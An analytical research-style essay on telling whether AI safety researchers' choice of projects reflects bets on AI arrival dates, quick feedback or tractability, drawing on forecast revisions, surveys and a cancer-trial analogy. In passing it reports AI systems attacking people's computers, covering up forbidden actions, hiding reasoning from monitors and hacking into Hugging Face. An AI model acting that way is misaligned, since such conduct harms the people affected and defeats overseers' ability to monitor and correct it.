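Most of these reasons would still hold if AI arrived late, but that doesn't show how much each one influenced the decision to work on current models. Google DeepMind says that either the feedback argument or the timeline argument is enough to motivate some of its approach. When either reason would be enough, the decision alone doesn't show which one led to it. The team also says that people confident of very long timelines won't share some of its urgency, so the expected date evidently made some difference.

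Even the timeline reason depends on more than dates. The team thinks early arrival is likely enough to take seriously and is the most important case to influence. A footnote adds that it is also among the easiest to study, because current systems will be more like the dangerous ones. These are the three factors in the formula for dividing effort, p, L and k, and all three favour working on early arrival. Someone who saw only the resulting work couldn't tell how much each factor contributed.

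Amodei also took arrival within a few years seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. In 2025 he argued for trying to reveal the inner workings of models fully before they became overwhelmingly powerful, and he believed that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Nanda's team saw the same approach stall and decided to settle for partial understanding. They disagreed mainly about whether complete understanding was tractable, which is enough to explain their different goals.

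The objections to the team's post also had little to do with arrival dates. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that not everyone thinks safety requires understanding intelligence from first principles. The two commenters could share the same forecast and still choose different projects. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it.

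Google may also have wanted its researchers to be more useful to the company. The team denies this, but the denial is weak evidence because the team would have to deny it even if it were true. Its stronger argument is that people outside the AI companies had already been making the case for working on current language models.

If tractability was the main reason for the change, evidence that reverse-engineering is easier than expected should bring people back to it, even if they still expect AI soon. Such evidence may have come in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata estimated that most neurons have one main function. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying that interpretability "might be far more tractable, possibly in the near term" than people had assumed. He had earlier left the subject pessimistic, so he, at least, has changed direction because the problem looked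 easier.

### Anthropic's reasons a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey was writing in December 2026, so 18 months runs to the middle of 2028. An outsider who knew nothing else might conclude that the team was betting on AI arriving by then.

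Lindsey's reasons concern problems Anthropic already has. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If staff can no longer catch problems by reading what a model writes, they need tools that inspect its internal activity.

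A company would have to deal with these problems even if transformative AI were twenty years away. That need is also separate from the feedback argument. When Nanda's team compared methods with Lindsey in 2025, Lindsey said that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and that he was wary of focusing on them too much. His team preferred to pick an interesting behaviour and experiment until they understood it. They could work this way partly because they were among the first to study the internals of each new model. The two teams have ended up doing similar work for different reasons.

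If present need explains Anthropic's change, the work should grow when incidents increase and shrink if companies learn to prevent them, regardless of forecasts. This will be hard to observe because more capable models can both cause more serious incidents and make people expect transformative AI sooner.

### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

Theoretical work can mislead an outsider in the opposite direction, because a person may do research that needs decades while expecting AI within a few years. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that AIs could finish such research. People can give those AIs good directions only for research that someone already understands fairly well, so human work on a neglected subject adds to the options, even if humans alone would need decades to make it useful. Without that work, people would have to rely more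 on the AIs' own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, and his argument doesn't assume any real chance that AI will arrive late.

Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar case on The Cognitive Revolution when Nathan Labenz asked whether someone who expected AI in 2063 would be alone in the field. Kidd said the field's main strategy, judged by resources, is to build AI that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the rest of AI. Such AI might do decades of technical work in a short period, so he argued that plans that would otherwise pay off in 2063 are worth pursuing now, because the better people understand them, the easier they will be to hand over to the AI. He added that work that depends on human trials might be harder to speed up.

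In reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably more use to a future AI researcher than no paper. He still thought that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from work on existing models and on policy, and if the theory is wrong, handing it over could entrench bad ideas. He also wondered whether theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

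Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten is a guess, but it helps show what a researcher's choice of theory reveals about her forecast. Suppose a slow project would do five times as much good as a quick one if finished before AI arrives, and the quick one is equally useful whenever AI comes. If an unfinished slow project is worthless, she should choose it only if she gives late arrival more than a 20% chance. If it keeps a tenth of its value, as he suggests, the threshold falls to 11%. If it keeps more than a fifth, the slow project is better even if she is certain that AI will come early, so her choice is not evidence about her forecast.

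The work's lasting value depends partly on whether AI can continue it, and so far AI has done best at problems with clear measurements. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an automated system reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, all of which had existing benchmarks, including three for privacy violations. Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research is still enormously challenging, and nobody has a benchmark for agent foundations.

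Whether AI will develop a theory further also depends on who directs the AI. One reader told Nesov that AIs doing research will work on what company leaders choose, so a theory those leaders don't respect may never be developed further. Another disagreed, because companies sell access to their models and outsiders can direct the research themselves. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own projects once AI could do research unaided, leaving outsiders too far behind to compete.

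A researcher who plans to hand her work over to AIs should behave differently from one who expects to finish it herself in 2045. She would concentrate on stating the problem clearly and finding ways to check proposed solutions, because the AIs may not be trustworthy. She might also try to win over the leaders of AI companies. She would put off anything that needs a lot of engineering until AI made engineering easy, so she would do almost nothing but theory in the years just before she expected AI to arrive.

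## Tests that separate timeline bets from tractability and quick feedback

One test is whether researchers change their work when forecasts of AI arrival change. Outsiders can't cause such a change, but some of the best-known forecasts moved by several years in 2025 and 2026. A move like that gives researchers reason to respond if they are betting on early arrival, but not if they study current models because they like quick results.

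### When forecasts change

When forecasts of AI's arrival move later, people betting on early arrival should put less effort into work that would be obsolete by the new date, and when forecasts move earlier, they should put in more. Testing this requires a record of when forecasts moved. The fullest is AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which covers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two co-authors of *AI 2027*. Both forecast the arrival of AGI, by which they mean AI that matches top human experts. Between the end of 2024 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2032 to 2035. Three months later, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

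Public forecasters' dates also moved later and then earlier. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 when about 1,500 people had answered, probably in early 2025. It was September 2032 in the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. By July, the median on Metaculus was November 2030.

Many forecasters rely on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table includes two changes to these measurements. "Automated coding" means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

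| When | Forecast or measurement | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2027 to 2028 | An argument that colleagues made from benchmark results |
| July 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the group's forecasting model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 to the end of 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, among other things |
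| November 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new forecasting model |
| January 2026 | Doubling time of time horizons since 2023 | 165 to 131 days | More test tasks |
| March 2026 | Time horizons of recent AI models | Up to 20% shorter | Correction of a statistical mistake |
| March to July 2026 | Public forecasters' median for general AI | September 2032 to November 2030 | Unknown |
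| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | New AI models, new data and changed judgements |
| April 2026 | Lifland's median for automated coding | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Mostly the same |
| Mid-2026 | Both men's medians | Slightly earlier | New methods, and a change in what they were forecasting |

Most of these changes are hard to use, because a new AI model can shorten forecasts and improve research tools at the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. If researchers did more experiments on current models that year, they may have expected AI sooner, or they may have found experiments easier. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found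 that nearly all forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. When they corrected their forecasts, they were responding to AI that had already made their colleagues' experiments easier.

Changes that come from re-analysing old evidence are better for this purpose. METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and retested 14 existing models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper. The re-analysis did not improve anyone's research tools. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 8.5 doublings, or 3.9 years at the old rate and 3.1 at the new one. Anyone extrapolating the trend would therefore have moved that date nearly ten months earlier without seeing a new model.

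The March correction was an even cleaner test, but it was too small to make many people change their research. METR (2026) explained that a penalty in its statistical model had made the curves relating task length to success too shallow, which inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut those horizons by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 131 days, progress makes up for a 20% cut in about six weeks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public would have cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, which is still only about three months of progress.

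Lifland's two revisions in 2025 were large, at two years each, and came at least partly from modelling, but they were only one man's, and most researchers may never have noticed them. The April 2026 revisions got more attention but had more mixed causes. Kokotajlo, for example, changed a judgement in response to a new model. He had assumed that automated coding would require AI to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and after seeing Opus 4.6 he lowered this to one-year tasks. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

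The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update shows how much a forecast can change without any new AI. One of its methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 times and the speed-up needed for automated coding at 20 times, and assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. The group also decided in this update to assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so its later medians aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones.

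Another event came close to a clean test for people outside Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The estimate drew on models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report persuaded many people to expect AI sooner. Outsiders had therefore learned about better models before they could use them. But Anthropic released the models soon afterward, and few people plan and start a new project that quickly.

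### Comparing organisations

Even a test based on a clean forecast revision needs a comparison group, because the mix of research also changes for other reasons. Suppose forecasters move their expected AI arrival dates to several years later, and an outsider records the share of new projects on current models before and after the revision, separately for organisations with dated plans and for the rest. The figures are invented.

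| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with dated plans | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Other organisations | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Difference | | | −6 points |

Both groups do less work on current models, perhaps because a funder has lost interest, but the share falls by 8 points at organisations with dated plans and by only 2 at the others. If the organisations with dated plans would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the other 6 points are their response to the new forecast. A preference for quick feedback can't easily explain that difference, since experiments on current models give feedback as quickly as before.

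The formula for dividing effort can roughly convert the 6-point difference into a change in odds, if we make the simplifying assumptions that all current-model work is aimed at early arrival, all other work is aimed at late arrival, and returns are logarithmic. Without the revision, the organisations with dated plans would have split their projects 68 to 32 between current-model and other work. They actually split them 62 to 38, so the odds they give early arrival have fallen by 23%. The same fall would take someone who had thought early and late arrival equally likely to a 43% chance of early arrival.

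A difference of 6 points could also be chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 200 projects, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way. To distinguish 6 points from zero, an outsider would need nearly 1,000 projects in each group both before and after the revision. The 2025 review of technical AI safety includes about 700 links for the whole field in a year, so the field is too small for this test unless the response is much larger or the outsider follows the same people through the change and records what each does next.

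The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to forecasts. Organisations with dated plans include the big AI companies, which have their own emergencies. At OpenAI, the time researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and grew faster after the company's models hacked into Hugging Face in July. An outsider comparing OpenAI with a university department would have seen a large shift towards current models just as public forecasts were getting earlier, and could have attributed the incident's effect to the forecasts.

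OpenAI's figures could help separate the effect of better tools from the effect of a forecast. Its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If better tools explain a shift in research, the shift should be largest in the work that agents help with most. If people are responding to a forecast, they should also do more of the preparation for early arrival that agents barely help with, such as agreeing on an emergency protocol with a company's managers.

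Around the beginning of 2026, many people moved their forecasts for AI's arrival later, but only for a few months. Most projects take longer than that, so researchers may have changed their minds and changed them back without changing their work. Counting only new projects and hires would make such a shift easier to detect, because people decide on those with their latest forecast in mind.

### Quick work on other subjects

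Experiments on current language models usually give quick feedback and test the kind of AI that would matter most if AI arrived soon. These two features attract different people, and some work has only one of them.

| | Current language models | Subjects that don't depend on today's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Attacking a model to find weaknesses; testing a monitoring method | Proofs that a computer can check; experiments on toy models of simple agents |
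| Slow feedback | Explaining the whole of a large model; studying how people's reliance on it changes over several years | Agent foundations; high-actuation spaces |

A toy model is an artificial system small enough for a researcher to understand completely. She can build one in an afternoon and know by evening whether her idea failed. A proof checker gives even faster feedback, because it either accepts or rejects each step. Someone who mainly wants quick feedback should find toy models and formal proofs about as attractive as attacking a chatbot. If researchers mostly choose to attack chatbots and ignore the other two, they must have another reason for preferring current models.

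That reason need not be a date. A person might expect AI in 2045 to descend from today's language models, or she might need a job at a company that sells them. So the comparison can show that feedback isn't the whole explanation, but it can't establish a timeline bet. Toy models are also easy to misclassify. Many are tiny neural networks, and a result about those may not hold for a new architecture, just as a result about Claude may not. Only toy models that don't depend on the architecture, such as simulated agents bargaining under fixed rules, belong in the right-hand column.

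The left-hand column can also help show whether quick feedback attracts researchers. People betting on early arrival can tolerate slow feedback if they finish in time, so a field full of them would contain many two-year projects from which they learn nothing until the end. If work on current models consists almost entirely of experiments that take a few weeks, quick feedback is probably part of the attraction.

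Recent progress in mathematics has made this comparison more useful. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. A theorist may now be able to get a proof in a day that would once have taken her a year, if she can state precisely what she wants to prove.

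Better AI gives people betting on early arrival and people who like quick feedback the same reason to do more experiments on current models. For theory, the two groups should respond differently. Better AI makes proofs faster, which should attract people who value feedback and tractability, but it also makes early arrival look more likely, which should discourage people who think theory will be ready too late. If the number of people proving theorems about corrigibility or idealised agents rises in 2027 while forecasts keep getting earlier, that would be good evidence that feedback and tractability matter more than dates. If the number stays flat even though proofs have become much faster, timeline bets become a more plausible explanation.

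A complication is that theorists who plan to leave unfinished work to AI systems might do more theory in 2027 because they think AI is close. But they would mostly publish well-stated problems rather than proofs.

### What cancer trials can teach

The economists Budish, Roin and Williams faced a similar problem in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), when they asked whether drug companies neglect research that takes a long time. Cancer drugs suit the question because their trials vary widely in length. A trial has to show that patients who take the drug live longer. Patients with late-stage cancer often die within months, so their trials can be short. Trials for early-stage cancer take longer because patients may live for many years, and researchers testing a drug that prevents cancer have to wait for healthy people to fall ill.

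The study's data show that private investment favors drugs that take a short time to complete over those that take longer, a pattern that Heidi Williams, one of the three economists, describes in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*. The economists judged the value of the years of life at stake to be large.

Their theoretical model has two possible causes for this. Companies may care too little about profits far in the future, or they may be responding sensibly to patents, which last for a fixed term. If a company files for a 20-year patent just before the trial begins, a 5-year trial leaves 15 years to sell the drug without competition, and a 15-year trial leaves 5. Even a perfectly patient company would then prefer the short trial.

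The arrival of AI affects a safety researcher much as a patent's expiry affects a drug company, because work finished too late is worth little or nothing. That deadline leads researchers to choose short projects, but so does a dislike of waiting, which is closer to short-termism. Someone who sees only their choices can't tell whether they have a deadline or are impatient.

Budish and colleagues analysed three remedies: redesigning patents, paying for particular kinds of research, and surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is something a trial can measure before patients die, such as whether a tumour has shrunk, that predicts whether they will live longer. Each remedy changes something different, so companies' responses would help show why they avoid long trials. If patents began when a drug went on sale, long trials would no longer use up patent time, and any remaining reluctance to run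 them would have to come from impatience or from the science. If regulators accepted a surrogate for one cancer but not for another, the wait would shrink only for the first. Companies that had avoided that cancer because of the wait should then return to it, but companies that thought its biology too hard should not.

AI safety researchers could use surrogates in the same way. Someone working on the theory of corrigibility, for example, might agree with her colleagues on a list of fifty situations that any good definition must handle. She could then test each new definition in an afternoon, although a complete theory might still be ten years away. This example separates wanting quick feedback from wanting to finish early better than cancer trials do. When a regulator accepts a surrogate endpoint, a company both learns the result sooner and can sell the drug sooner. The list gives the theorist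 faster feedback without making her theory ready any earlier.

A training programme could test this by running two advertisements for the same ten-year problem, identical except that one includes a list of test situations. If 20 people apply to the plain version and 50 to the version with tests, the extra 30 had been avoiding slow feedback, since the work would pay off on the same date in both. If 20 people apply to each, the lack of feedback wasn't what kept people away.

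A bad surrogate would make the result misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers learned little from their quick scores for autoencoders, and people with that experience might ignore the advertisement with tests because they don't trust the tests. An outsider could then wrongly conclude that these people think AI will arrive too soon for the work to matter.

### Posts that last for years

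How long a job lasts doesn't depend on how quickly the work gives feedback. For example, an evaluator on a five-year contract can test a new model every week. Long commitments are therefore useful evidence of timeline bets, particularly when someone could do the same daily work without one.

Suppose a government institute lets its evaluators either start testing models immediately or first spend a year studying hardware security, which would make them 50% more effective. The course instructors mark exercises every day, so feedback is quick either way. If an evaluator has T years before AI arrives, starting now gives her T years of work, and taking the course gives her the equivalent of 1.5 × (T − 1). The two are equal when T is 3, so someone who turns down the course because of timing must expect AI to arrive in less than about three years.

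Outsiders can find similar choices in public sources. Job advertisements usually include the length of the post, and universities announce new professors. The number of people who start long posts is more informative than the number of long posts advertised, because institutions often advertise them out of habit.

People also have ordinary reasons to avoid long commitments, such as wanting to live near a partner or having a visa or grant that lasts only two years. A comparison group helps account for these. If 40% of new graduates in another branch of machine learning take posts of at least three years, and only 25% of those entering AI safety do, the difference needs an explanation specific to safety. It could be expected arrival dates, or it could be that safety organisations are young and can't guarantee they will exist in three years.

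A long contract may also commit the employer much more than the employee. Someone who can resign with three months' notice gives up little by accepting a five-year post, even if she expects AI in two. She gives up more if she must first spend years on preparation that is useful only later, as a doctoral student does. She can't get that time back, so an outsider should record preparation time separately from contract length.

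### Asking about 2045

The most direct test is to ask researchers what they would work on if they knew transformative AI would arrive after 2045. This rules out early arrival without changing their skills or tastes.

A good survey would put the question to a random part of the sample and ask everyone else only what they plan to work on next year, since some people are about to change subject anyway. The question should also specify the kind of AI. Otherwise many people will assume that AI in 2045 won't be a language model, and their answers will reflect the change in architecture as well as the date. Wording such as "Suppose you knew that transformative AI would arrive after 2045, and that it would be built much like today's models" is clumsier, but it makes the answers easier to interpret.

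One hypothetical question is not enough, because some people have two reasons for their work and either would be sufficient. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described parts of its approach that way. If such a person were told that AI was twenty years off, she would continue her current work because it gives quick feedback. If she were promised equally quick feedback on slower research, she would still continue her current work because she expects AI soon. The survey would have to change both conditions at once for some respondents. The invented figures below show how the four versions of the question might come out.

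| What respondents are told | Would work on current models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| AI will arrive after 2045 | 45% |
| Slow projects will now give feedback within two weeks | 60% |
| Both | 25% |

The later date alone moves 25% of respondents away from current models, and quicker feedback alone moves 10%. If nobody had two sufficient reasons, the two changes together would move at most 35%. They move 45%, so at least 10% of respondents have both reasons and would stay if only one disappeared. A survey with only the question about 2045 would have classed them as indifferent to dates.

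The obvious weakness is that researchers can easily say they would do something they wouldn't. They may like to think they would do deep, patient work if they had time, but some would keep running experiments on chatbots even if they had until 2060. The best check would be to ask the same people again after a real change in forecasts and see whether those who said they would change their work had started to.

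### What 53 experts thought worth doing

Existing surveys can't replace that question, but one lets an outsider compare the effort in an area with how useful experts think it is. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, in 20 categories, after consulting about 15 specialists. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas, and 53 (about 10%) answered between December 2024 and March 2025.

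Experts chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get each area's promise score.

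| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
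| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas were ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Traditional machine learning theory, including research on why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still work well, came near the bottom. People can often study such questions in small networks, where results come quickly, so quick feedback wasn't enough to earn a high rating. We can infer little from these low ratings about agent foundations, because its safety theory is a different subject.

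The experts also rated some areas as important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. The summary gives eight such areas, but the full results list nine. Six concern security: controlling access to models, protecting the supply chain, stopping models from copying themselves to outside computers, guarding their weights, isolating the computers they run on, and detecting tampering with models or data. The other three are understanding how language models reason, eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), and iterated distillation and amplification (a way of training AI on tasks too hard for people to judge). All nine averaged at least 4 for importance and between 2.75 and 3.5 for tractability.

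The tractability question has a two-year time limit, so even an expert who expected AI in 2060 would have to give a low rating to a problem that needs ten years, because hardly any progress would be measurable in two. Experts would therefore rate evaluations high and slow research low whatever they believed about arrival dates. The importance question has no time limit, but its threshold of 100 deaths is so far below the scale of transformative AI that someone with no view on arrival dates could answer it.

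Most areas also had very few raters. The experts made 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on at least one of the two questions. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third place.

Subject to those limits, the ratings differ much less than effort does. The top area scores 21.25, and controlling access to models, the area whose tractability falls furthest below its importance, scores about 13, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. By comparison, the review of the field's agendas has 12 evaluators for each theorist. This doesn't show that dates explain the rest of the gap, because the ratio between scores depends on where the rating scale starts. "Strongly agree" doesn't mean five times as much as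 "strongly disagree", and if the answers ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same two areas would be 2 to 1 apart.

It is safer to compare two areas with the same score. "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" and "validating and applying interpretability methods" both score 17.5. Experts thought the first more important and the second more tractable. If the field divided its effort by these scores alone, the two would get about the same. But since the survey, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved from trying to understand models fully towards applying what they have. Expected arrival dates may explain this shift to quicker work, but so may the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders. Only three or four people rated the slower area, mechanistic understanding, so its true score could easily be much higher or lower.

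Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published no control research between 2022 and mid-2024. Experts rated such work 4 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, so a low opinion of it is unlikely to explain why they published none.

Any comparison like this is partly circular. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people through the papers those people had written and asked them to rate the areas they knew. Someone who has spent three years testing models for deception probably chose that work because she thought it important and tractable, so her rating partly repeats that judgment. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this matters. Ratings from people who know an area but don't work in it would be more independent.

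A future version could also have experts rate tractability twice, once for the next two years and once for the next fifteen. Suppose an expert gives eliciting latent knowledge a 3 over two years and a 5 over fifteen, gives evaluations a 4 over both periods, and thinks the two areas are equally important. If she still works on evaluations, either she doubts that she has fifteen years or she doesn't want to wait that long for results. Asking her what she would work on if AI arrived after 2045 would help show which.

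## Comparing the inferred bet with stated forecasts

Many people in the field have said when they expect AI to arrive, but nobody has asked a large sample of safety researchers what they would work on if it arrived after 2045. An outsider can use the stated forecasts to apply Manski's remedy, which is to divide people's effort by their stated probabilities and then judge whether the leverage and tractability they must be assuming are believable.

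### The leaders' survey of February 2026

The most suitable forecasts come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February the organisers asked attendees about AGI, the risk of catastrophe and where the community should put its resources. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

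The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. It asked when this would be feasible, whether or not employers had adopted it. Several respondents said that including manual jobs made their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
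| People who answered | 48 | 59 |
| Median year | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

Of the leaders surveyed, 22% gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% by 2035. These figures show how much the leaders' central estimates differ, but an individual can be much less certain than that spread suggests. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

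Respondents also rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, from −2 to +2. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, slightly in favour of fewer. People whose 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more, while people with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. This is rare evidence that leaders' forecasts correlate with how they want resources allocated. It doesn't show that the forecasts cause those preferences, because people with earlier dates also tended to think catastrophe more likely, though that correlation was weak (−0.25).

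Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the survey's description of its respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the field. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the people most central to it, then polled them. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also found the question about resources confusing, since some people might have answered as if total resources could grow and others as if they were fixed.

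Another commenter listed five groups outside the cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. Someone else pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

The organiser agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain beliefs, but thought Kulveit overestimated the influence of the memos. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

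To solve for leverage, an outsider needs forecasts from the people whose effort she is counting, so a biased sample is fine if the workforce is biased in the same way. The summit's dates would suit a count of staff at AI safety organisations fairly well, but they may not suit a count of conference papers, since that would combine academics' effort with another group's forecasts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. In late 2024, they gave 2042 as the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

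### Solving for leverage

The summit's medians suggest that a typical respondent gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, 25% in 2031–2033 and 50% later. If leverage and tractability were the same in every period, this respondent would want half of all effort to go to preparing for arrival after 2033.

The field's actual split is unknown. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, writes that it could be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards different timelines, but nobody has done so for the whole field. Suppose that 60% goes to early arrival, 25% to middle and 15% to late. With logarithmic returns, dividing each share by its probability gives leverage times tractability:

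early: 60 / 25 = 2.4

middle: 25 / 25 = 1

late: 15 / 50 = 0.3

This split makes sense only if effort is worth eight times as much under early arrival as under late arrival (2.4 / 0.3), assuming problems are equally tractable in every period. The next table shows how that ratio changes with the split and with tractability.

| Split of effort | Equal tractability | Early problems twice as tractable as late ones | Late problems twice as tractable as early ones |
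|---|---|---|---|
| 50/25/25 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 60/25/15 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 70/20/10 | 14 | 7 | 28 |

Moving ten percentage points from early to late arrival halves the ratio. Moving five points from middle and five from late to early nearly doubles it. The ratio is most sensitive to the late share because that share is small, so an outsider who misses a few theorists will overestimate how much leverage the field sees in early arrival.

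The ratio also depends on how quickly returns diminish and how long results stay useful. With square-root returns, the 60/25/15 split requires a ratio of only 4. Separately, if quick projects help whenever AI arrives, and medium ones help under both middle and late arrival, part of the 60% also prepares for later dates. The weight on late arrival is still 15, but the weight on middle arrival is 25 − 15 = 10 and the weight on early arrival is 60 − 25 = 35. Dividing these weights by the probabilities gives a ratio of about 4.7.

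Respondents' disagreement about dates has a similar effect. Someone who gives the three periods probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% needs a ratio of only 2.4 to justify the split, while someone who gives them 15%, 20% and 65% needs about 17. Both could have attended the summit, since their 50% dates would be 2030 and roughly 2036.

### Forecasts that have since moved

The survey is ten months old, and some prominent forecasters have changed their minds since METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.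 In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

The rest of the field may have moved less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus among people who fear AI risks is still that the worst are more likely a few years away than a few months. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. It published richer data than METR could, because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence.

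If a new survey gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for early, middle and late arrival, the same 60/25/15 split would require a ratio of 2, meaning that effort is worth twice as much under early arrival as under late arrival. With probabilities of 64%, 20% and 16%, the split would require effort to be worth the same under both. If the probability of early arrival were even higher relative to late arrival, the split would imply that effort is worth less under early arrival.

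An outsider should compare people's work with the forecasts they held when they chose it. People chose most of their 2025 work before their forecasts changed, so comparing that work with their December 2026 forecasts doesn't show that they see little leverage in early arrival. The new forecasts should be used only to judge whether the old split of effort still makes sense.

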